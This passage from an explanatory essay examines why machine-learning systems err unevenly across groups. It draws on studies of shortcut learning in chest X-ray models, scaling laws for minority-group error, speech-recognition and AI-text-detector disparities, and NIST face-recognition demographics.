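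Coston proposes a different test. The designer names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation for an admissions algorithm, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race. Write L(Y) for the algorithm's average error as a predictor of outcome Y, after an adjustment that makes the outcomes comparable. The algorithm passes if the data give good statistical evidence that

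L(unacceptable outcome) > L(acceptable outcome)

for every acceptable outcome. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference. In Coston's own admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

Whoever uses the test has to know what to suspect. The health-spending algorithm would probably have passed with race as the unacceptable outcome, since Black and white patients had nearly the same average score, so the score revealed little about race. It might have failed with high spending as the unacceptable outcome and chronic illness as the acceptable one, but anyone who thought of that comparison would already have seen the problem with the label.

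### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can also go wrong when its labels are sound. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that accompanies the label in its training data but that the designers did not mean it to use. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what such models learn.

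The problem came from the training data. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups took them from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, using 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 comparison images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label almost perfectly. A model could score well by recognising where an image came from, without learning anything about the disease.

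DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random image with COVID-19 higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the original sources but 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected the Spanish images to make better training data, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But models trained on them generalized no better. Their AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

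The usual test missed the problem because its images came from the same sources as the training data, so the shortcut worked on them too. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models lost just as much performance at new hospitals, and the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

To identify the shortcuts, the researchers mapped which parts of an image most affected a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the corners of the image, arrows or laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. For the image without it, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches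 of the same size had a much smaller effect.

Testing a model at another hospital is better but may still overstate its accuracy. In more than one dataset, patients' positions and the direction of the X-ray beam differed between patients with and without the disease, so a shortcut based on these differences could also work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that clinical use of such models was likely to be rare or nonexistent.

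Unlike the health-spending algorithm, which predicted just what its designers had requested, these models were gaming their specification, through a loophole in the data.

Some evidence suggests that medical training helps people avoid or find such loopholes. DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working towards doctorates in computer science, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, and they recommended involving clinicians in study design and data collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists with three curated by medical professionals. Only the computer scientists' dataset had shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast. However, the comparison covered only four datasets and two kinds of shortcut, and one of the three medical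 datasets was the source of the Spanish COVID-19 images that DeGrave and colleagues had found unreliable in combination with others.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that neural networks can exploit cues in medical images that are not obvious to people, so even experts may miss them when they inspect the images. But reviewers don't need medical training to ask where the images came from and whether each hospital supplied images of both sick and healthy patients.

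### Newer medical models

Shortcuts and badly chosen labels have remained a problem since the pandemic. Many chest X-ray models learn to predict several findings at once, using labels taken from radiologists' reports. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that this training encourages a model to use one finding as a stand-in for another that often appears with it, and its experiments indicate that leading models may do so.

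Researchers have studied hospital signatures most closely in pathology, where foundation models turn images of tissue into numerical descriptions that other programs use to classify cancers. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and these differences can be more prominent in the descriptions than the disease. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues found strong traces of the hospital in all ten models they tested. When a program misclassified a cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other tissue from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a larger study by Kömen and colleagues scored the robustness of 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877, with none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better, but even correcting both the images and the descriptions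 did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models further training to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. Average robustness rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and overall performance on other tasks also improved. Before this training, one model grouped images of lymph nodes by hospital and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards it grouped them by cancer and not by hospital, even though the training had included no images from any of the five hospitals. The method did not work equally well for every model, and the weakest still reached a robustness of only 0.63.

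Removing every trace of the hospital is not always desirable. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model may contain information about the hospital without relying on it, and that hospitals differ in medically important ways, such as how ill their patients are. The review cites an experiment by Zhang that removed almost all information about the hospital from one model's descriptions, reducing the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579. The AUC for detecting disease fell slightly, from 0.982 to 0.961, which could mean that the model had lost a shortcut or some real information about disease.

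General-purpose models can answer test questions by using clues in the wording. For *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying medical image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66 per cent right with the images and 38 per cent without them, while random guessing would have scored 20. Its score without images fell to 20 per cent when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original options had contained clues. An educated guess is not a fault in itself, but the researchers also swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but its high score on the original questions had not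 shown that it was reading the images.

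## How narrow training data produces uneven errors

Even with the right label and no shortcut to exploit, a model can make far more mistakes on people who rarely appear in its training data. Training reduces average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. The model also has few examples from which to learn what is distinctive about the group. A dataset that mirrors the population exactly can therefore still produce a model that works badly for a minority.

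### Small groups in a large average

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, begin with an identity. If γ_g is group g's share of the population and R_g is its error rate, the overall error rate is

R = γ₁R₁ + γ₂R₂ + …

with one term for each group. Suppose one group makes up 95 per cent of users and has an error rate of 1 per cent, while the other makes up 5 per cent and has an error rate of 20 per cent. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent, so the system is 98.05 per cent accurate. If both groups had an error rate of 1 per cent, accuracy would be 99 per cent. A twentyfold gap between the groups therefore costs less than one point of overall accuracy, even though the small group suffers just over half of all the errors.

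Training weights each group's errors by the group's share of the training data. With a 95 to 5 split, minimising average error can add up to 19 points of error in the small group for each point it removes in the large group. This trade-off arises only if the model cannot fit both groups well. A more flexible model may avoid it, but it still has few examples of the small group to learn from.

The identity holds for measures that average over individual cases, such as the error rate, but not for the AUC, which compares pairs of cases that may come from different groups.

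### How error falls with more examples

Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula for how a group's error changes with the amount of data:

R_g ≈ a_g / n_g^p + b_g / n^q + c_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is error that any example can reduce. The last term, c_g, is error that more data will not reduce. A simple case is a linear model in which two groups share every coefficient except the intercept. Examples from either group help estimate the shared coefficients, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept.

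Suppose that p is 1/2, that a_g is 1 for both groups, and that the data contain 9,500 examples of one group and 500 of the other. The first term is 1/√9,500, or about 1.0 percentage point, for the larger group and 1/√500, or about 4.5 points, for the smaller. The smaller group's term is about 4.4 times as large, and halving it would take 2,000 examples of that group instead of 500.

An exponent near 1/2 fits some data well. When Rolf and colleagues trained models to sort pictures of animals and vehicles, they estimated exponents of 0.47 and 0.54 for the two groups. In their other four datasets, which covered skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes, the exponents for a group's own examples ranged from about 0.02 to 0.21. With an exponent of 0.2, the smaller group's term in the example above would be only 1.8 times as large, but halving that term would take 32 times as many examples.

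These estimates are rough, and Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values can fit the same results. Alloula, Jones and colleagues had more trouble fitting the law to chest X-rays in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025). For male patients, they estimated the first term's coefficient at 278, with a standard deviation of 647. The law is more useful for its general shape than for predicting a particular group's error.

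### Choosing the mix of data

A designer who cares only about average error might expect the best training data to match the population. Rolf and colleagues prove that, under their scaling law, this is usually wrong. If the exponents are the same for every group, the share of the data that group g should supply is

(γ_g a_g)^(1/(p+1)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups.

If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, p is 1/2, and a_g is the same for both groups, the minority should supply about 19 per cent of the data. This is because 0.1^(2/3) is 0.215 and 0.9^(2/3) is 0.932, so the minority's share is 0.215/(0.215 + 0.932).

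The reason is diminishing returns. In data that match the population, the minority has a ninth as many examples as the majority, and one more example lowers its error 27 times as much. That improvement applies to a ninth as many people, so it still lowers the average error three times as much. The table shows the own-group term, in percentage points, for 10,000 examples with a_g equal to 1.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority | Majority | Population average |
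|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.16 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 19% | 2.29 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Raising the minority's share from 10 to 19 per cent barely changes the average but cuts the minority's term by more than a quarter. Equal shares close the gap completely but raise the average. The result depends on a_g. If the minority's value were less than a third of the majority's, meaning that its cases took far fewer examples to learn, its best share would fall below 10 per cent.

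Rolf and colleagues found support for this when they varied the mix of groups in all five of their datasets while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Overall error changed little across the middle range of mixes, but error within each group could change considerably. At the extremes, overall error sometimes rose too, as it did for skin lesions when less than 20 per cent of the images came from patients aged 55 or over.

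Finding the best mix in advance is harder. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to forecast which mix would minimise error on the worse-served genre. On average, the forecast mix did better for that genre than proportional or equal shares, without raising overall error. But when they planned a dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent across ten trials.

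### When the mix makes no difference

Rebalancing data can be expensive, and Alloula and colleagues found that it often has no effect. They used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They trained a model on a random sample of each, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 11 mixes of the same size, in which a group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

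The chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. Across all the groups in the three real-world datasets, training on all of a group's data instead of none raised accuracy for that group by between 0 and about 14 points.

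Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for this variation. Extra data might have helped a group most if the group was rare at first, if the model had done badly on it, or if one label was much more common in it than the other. None of the three consistently predicted the benefit, although the last two were closely related to it in the online comments.

The researchers' explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it turns each input before answering. If two groups' representations overlap, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. A model that sorts digits into odd and even has to tell a 3 from an 8, but it can ignore their colour. Removing digits below five from the fine-tuning data sharply reduced accuracy on those digits, while removing red digits hardly changed accuracy on red digits.

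In the scaling law, a_g is close to zero for groups whose representations overlap, so a group's own examples help it little more than other groups' examples do. Rolf and colleagues describe what happens when a group needs its own data, and Alloula and colleagues offer a way to predict whether it does.

They measure separation by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups' representations fall in any given region. It is 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Their theorem considers two models that use the same representation but learned their final step from different mixes. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among cases with the same label, then

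|difference in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|

where both differences are between the two models. A small separation thus limits how much the mix can matter. The theorem does not show that a large separation makes the mix matter, and it does not compare one group's accuracy with another's. A group could do badly under every mix.

The limit is also loose. The distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, which would allow a group's accuracy to change by 34 points even if overall accuracy stayed the same. In the real datasets, when the researchers retrained only the final step, as the theorem assumes, no group's accuracy changed by more than about 2 points on average. The main practical evidence for their explanation is therefore the correlation between separation and sensitivity, which they also found when they trained whole models from scratch.

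The inequality can also fail when a label is more common in one group than in the other, which the stated assumptions do not exclude. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another have a disease, the groups are equally large and the representation contains no information about the disease. A model fine-tuned on the first group will classify everyone as ill, and one fine-tuned on the second will classify everyone as healthy. Both models are right half the time overall and ε is zero, so the theorem implies that accuracy should not change in either group. But accuracy in the first group is 90 per cent with the first model and 10 per cent with the second. The inequality does hold for balanced accuracy, the measure Alloula and colleagues used in their experiments, which gives both labels equal weight.

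Despite those limits, separation is still a useful guide to which data to collect. In two large radiology models, Alloula and colleagues found that X-ray procedure and camera position separated images more than patients' sex or race did. Balancing the data by procedure or position raised accuracy within groups by 2 or 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. They warn against using such results as a reason not to invest in data on marginalised groups. For instance, comparing white with non-white patients can hide differences among the non-white patients.

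### Adding data, reweighting and protecting the worst-served group

The most direct fix is to collect more examples of the group with the higher error rate, as companies did for face analysis after the Gender Shades audit. This fails if the labels are wrong for that group, if the group's error rate is already about as low as it can get, or if its examples add no information beyond what other groups' examples provide. Extra data can also make a model worse. In Rolf and colleagues' full training set of 16,965 skin-lesion images, 7,401 came from one study and showed only benign lesions. Leaving those images out raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Data collection can also subject people to surveillance or use their data without proper consent.

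Designers who cannot collect more data can use importance weighting, which makes some examples count for more. If α_g is group g's share of the training data, the model minimises

the sum over groups of (γ_g / α_g) × (total loss on group g's examples)

where loss is the penalty for a poor answer. A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population but 1 per cent of the data gets a weight of 10. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss that representative data would give, but it is noisier. A hundred photographs that each count ten times are still only a hundred photographs, and one wrong label among them does the damage of ten. The method cannot help a group with no examples at all. It also changes nothing when the data already match the population, because every weight is then 1. In the example with 95 and 5 per cent of users, it would leave the small group's error rate at 20 per cent.

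Group distributionally robust optimisation ignores population shares and concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. The model minimises

the largest, over all groups, of (average loss on group g's examples).

Suppose designers can choose between a model with error rates of 1 and 20 per cent for the two groups and another with rates of 3 and 10 per cent. Ordinary training would favour the first, because its average is 1.95 per cent against 3.35. The robust method would favour the second. The majority would then have three times as many errors, perhaps with no benefit to the worst group if its errors come from blurred images or unreliable labels that no model could overcome. A model can also easily memorise a small group's training examples, so a low loss on them may not carry over to new people.

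In Rolf and colleagues' two image tasks, the robust method reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. Weighting had little effect in two of the other three datasets and made results worse in the third. Both methods helped most when a group was almost missing from the data, but neither helped as much as a well-chosen mix of groups would have. Both methods also require someone to decide which groups to count and to record who belongs to them.

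### Speech recognition

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five companies on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They measured the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. It averaged 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The disparity was much greater among the worst transcripts, with at least half the words wrong in over 20 per cent of Black speakers' samples but under 2 per cent of white speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

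The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers used identical phrases. This suggested that the problem lay in the acoustic model, which interprets sounds, rather than in vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke suggested that the companies had trained their systems mostly on white Americans' speech, which was a plausible conjecture. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the recordings of Black and white speakers came from different interview projects, which weakened the comparison.

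A recent test partly addresses that weakness. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine openly available models on recordings of Americans who had all read the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model, and their gap with white speakers was statistically significant for eight of the nine. The table compares two of these models with the 2020 averages, which came from different recordings.

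| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3, 2026 test | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2026 test | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Whisper treats the groups almost equally, with a gap within the margin of error. But Qwen transcribes Black speakers more accurately, despite a disparity ratio of three to one. A company that chose by the ratio alone would pick the system that serves Black speakers worse. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the disparity. Progress for one group can also come with a setback for another. The largest Whisper model narrowed the gap between Black and white speakers, but it made more errors on Indian-accented speech than the smallest one, largely because it added words nobody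 had said.

Larger models and more data have not reliably closed the gaps between accents either. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. They compared a standard American or British accent with whichever accent had the most errors. The comparison covered regional and second-language accents, not Black American speech. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

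Metzger and colleagues trace this instability to the tests that developers choose. Of 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports, only 12 considered a range of accents. Developers would therefore notice if a new system handled standard American English badly, but they might miss the same problem with other accents. In the most extreme case, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, which was designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, than with a version of Whisper.

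*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two features of speech as possible causes of recognition errors, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. One feature is a shortened ending, such as "tes'" for "test", and the other is a missing "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The missing verb raised the word error rate more, while the shortened ending mainly affected recognition of the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

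Some dialects are scarce in training data, which gives some reason to expect uneven errors across dialects. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in open collections of training text. Common quality filters, which use a proxy for good writing, reduce that share further because they remove African American English more often than they remove mainstream American English. Balancing the data may not be enough to make errors even. Mojarad and Tang also cite a study of Irish in which a system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still recognised some dialects better than others.

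### Skin disease

More diverse training data can reduce uneven errors, as one study in dermatology showed. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 images of skin disease across a range of skin tones, with each diagnosis confirmed by laboratory tests. Leading models did markedly worse on these images, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Fine-tuning models on the new images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

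The number of images was small, which fits the scaling law's prediction that a group's first examples help the most. The laboratory tests may also have mattered. Dermatologists, who often label training images, also did worse on dark skin, so a larger collection labelled by eye could have contained more errors for the very patients it was meant to help. But the result comes from one curated collection, and medical models often lose accuracy at a new hospital.

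### AI-text detectors

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61.3 per cent of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1 per cent of the Americans'. All seven mislabelled the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays.

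Liang and colleagues attributed the false alarms to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity, and so does writing with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes their experiments, which supported this explanation. False alarms fell substantially when they had ChatGPT make the word choices in the Chinese students' essays sound more native, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays.

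If a detector flags any text with low perplexity, its errors come from that proxy, not from a shortage of training essays. Like Nikon's blink warning, it applies one cut-off to everyone. Adding essays by non-native writers to the training data would not change the rule, but testing the detector on such essays would have exposed the problem.

Later results are better but inconsistent. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický ran a 2025 commercial detector on the same two sets of essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1 per cent of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans'. Its scores were almost unrelated to perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap. The detector company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification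 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

The direction of the effect can also depend on the language. Al Ali and colleagues found that Czech text by non-native writers had higher perplexity than text by native writers, probably because grammatical mistakes are hard to predict and there are many ways to make them in Czech. None of the three kinds of detector they tested on Czech was consistently biased against non-native writers.

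The choice of detector may matter more than any general tendency among detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers from before ChatGPT's spread. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0 per cent with one detector to 100 per cent with another. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. It did include a version of each manuscript edited by a native speaker. Editing cut false alarms from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent with one detector but raised them from 19.9 to 27.3 per cent with another, so writers could not rely on more native-sounding English to avoid being flagged.

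## Facial recognition: error rates by skin type, sex and place of development

Researchers have measured how error rates differ between groups of people more thoroughly in face recognition than in almost any other use of AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs hundreds of developers' algorithms on the same photographs and publishes the results. Because the developers come from many countries, the results can also show whether an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on people who live where it was developed.

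### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition algorithm finds the face in a photograph, then uses a neural network to turn it into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity until photographs of the same person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The network has no built-in information about particular people. In use, it usually describes people who were not in its training photographs, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*.

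The algorithm then computes a similarity score for two vectors, often the cosine of the angle between them. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. In an invented example with only two numbers per face, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) score 0.6. With a match threshold of 0.9, the system would report a match for the first pair only.

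Verification, or one-to-one matching, makes a single comparison to check a claimed identity, for example when someone unlocks a phone or shows a passport. Identification, or one-to-many searching, compares one photograph with everyone in a database. If f is the false positive rate of a single comparison and the database holds N people, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it returns at least one false match is

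1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when that product is small.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, a search of all 500 faces will produce one about once in 2,000 searches, so 10,000 visitors a day will cause about five false alarms. This calculation does not apply to some search algorithms, which adjust their scores to the database. Many police searches use no threshold, and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for a person to review.

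A classifier assigns the face in a single photograph to a category, such as male or female. It does not compare the photograph with others or determine whose face it is.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face analysis, tested classification rather than recognition. Computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how often commercial systems mistook women for men or men for women.

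Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. They counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. They then built a more balanced benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

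| Benchmark | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Parliamentarians | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

They tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on photos of the parliamentarians. The table shows how often each system assigned the wrong gender.

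| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and two of the systems did not do much better than that for darker-skinned women. A benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people would have made this hard to see. With the same error rates in each group, Microsoft's average error would have been 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3.

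Photograph quality varied between parliaments, which could have created a false difference in error rates between African and Nordic faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis with only the South African members and found the same pattern. All three companies later reduced their errors on darker-skinned women.

Grother and colleagues object that this kind of research has been widely cited as evidence about face recognition, which it did not test. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes the same objection to news reports of the 35 per cent figure. The objection is correct, because classifying a person's sex and matching photographs use different algorithms, and a system that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two photographs of her accurately.

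### NIST's 2019 study

Grother and colleagues measured the equivalent effects in recognition by testing 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots had labels for race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

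False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and least common among eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

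False negatives followed no such consistent pattern. In the mugshots, which police take with equipment designed to photograph people of all races well, Black people had the lowest rate of any group. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

A group can have both more false positives and fewer false negatives than another. If an algorithm gives one group higher scores whether two photographs show the same person or different people, more strangers will pass a fixed threshold and fewer true matches will fall below it. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere had found this pattern when they compared mugshots of African Americans and white Americans. According to Grother and colleagues, many academic studies miss it because they report each group's false negatives at the same false positive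 rate. This effectively gives each group its own threshold, whereas most real systems use one threshold for everyone.

The number of false matches in a test also depends on how the tester pairs strangers. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random. A company that tested only random pairs could badly underestimate how often its system would confuse people who look alike.

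The size of the gaps depended heavily on the developer. False negative rates ranged from below 0.5 per cent to above 10 per cent. According to NIST's announcement of the study, many algorithms, but not all, produced more false positives for African American women in searches of 1.6 million mugshots, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for a few algorithms, including ones from the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC.

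The test data may also have been faulty. The Security Industry Association notes that one of the best algorithms falsely matched about 1 per cent of pairs of people born in Somalia, but only 0.07 per cent of pairs born in neighbouring Ethiopia. The Association suggests that the data were mislabelled or that officials took the photographs differently. Mislabelling could have this effect, because if one person appears in a database under two identities, a correct match between them counts as a false positive. But such an error in one country's data would not explain a pattern that covers much of Africa and East Asia.

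### Algorithms developed in China

Several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than on white faces. According to NIST's announcement, US-developed algorithms had similarly high false positive rates for Asians, African Americans and native groups, while some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. In NIST slides, some Chinese algorithms are also reported to have produced more false matches among Europeans.

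This is the most direct evidence that an algorithm's place of development matters, because every algorithm processed the same photographs. If the high error rates on East Asian faces came from poor lighting, mislabelled identities or the faces being harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had them too. The reversal shows that algorithms differ in how they measure the similarity of faces.

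Chinese companies were also good at face recognition. Yitu, a Chinese company, came first in three of NIST's tests with visa photographs in September 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*. By August 2020, seven of the ten leading algorithms were Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Better engineering might reduce errors for everyone, but it would not explain why some of these algorithms did worse on Europeans than on East Asians.

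An earlier study, *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), found a similar effect. Phillips and colleagues combined the scores of eight Western algorithms and, separately, of five from China, Japan and South Korea. At the low false positive rates that security systems need, the Western combination was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian one on East Asian faces. Place of development did not fully determine the result, because over the full range of false positive rates both combinations were more accurate on white faces, though the gap was much larger for the Western one.

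Chinese developers may have trained on more East Asian faces, which would explain this result, but Grother and colleagues did not see any developer's training data or try to establish causes. They treat a developer's location as a stand-in for the mix of races in its training data, and in NIST's announcement Grother called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse data may help.

Choices about testing could also produce the reversal. A company whose staff and customers are mostly Chinese is likely to notice false matches between Chinese people and keep working until they are rare, while a company in California might notice other mistakes first. The thresholds developers recommend, which tend to be based on their own trials, cannot explain the reversal, because moving a single threshold raises or lowers false positives for every group. NIST's results do not separate the effects of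 training data, testing and developers' own experience.

Where an algorithm was developed is also only a rough guide to its error rates across groups. The reversal occurred in a number of Chinese algorithms but not all, and algorithms from some companies outside China had no detectable gap between groups. There is no comparable evidence for African faces because the results do not identify a set of African-developed algorithms to compare with the rest.

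### Accuracy and gaps since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate. Grother (2026) illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. He also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first even when the search photograph was a full profile taken ten years later. The remaining failures mostly involve very poor images, injuries, children or photographs taken many years apart.

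Good performance is no longer confined to a few companies. In March 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs missed 1.08 per cent of true matches at a threshold that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that differences in accuracy between companies have also narrowed in one-to-many searches.

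The gaps between groups have been more persistent. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate, but with errors that are generally uneven across groups. False positives are still more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, with exceptions. In September 2026, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* reported that gaps also remained in the latest one-to-one results.

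NIST's one-to-many test shows how large the differences between groups can be. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for eastern European women who are not in the database returns a false match. In one example, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40 per cent of searches. In another, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high. But in a third, no group's rate is more than three times that of eastern European women.

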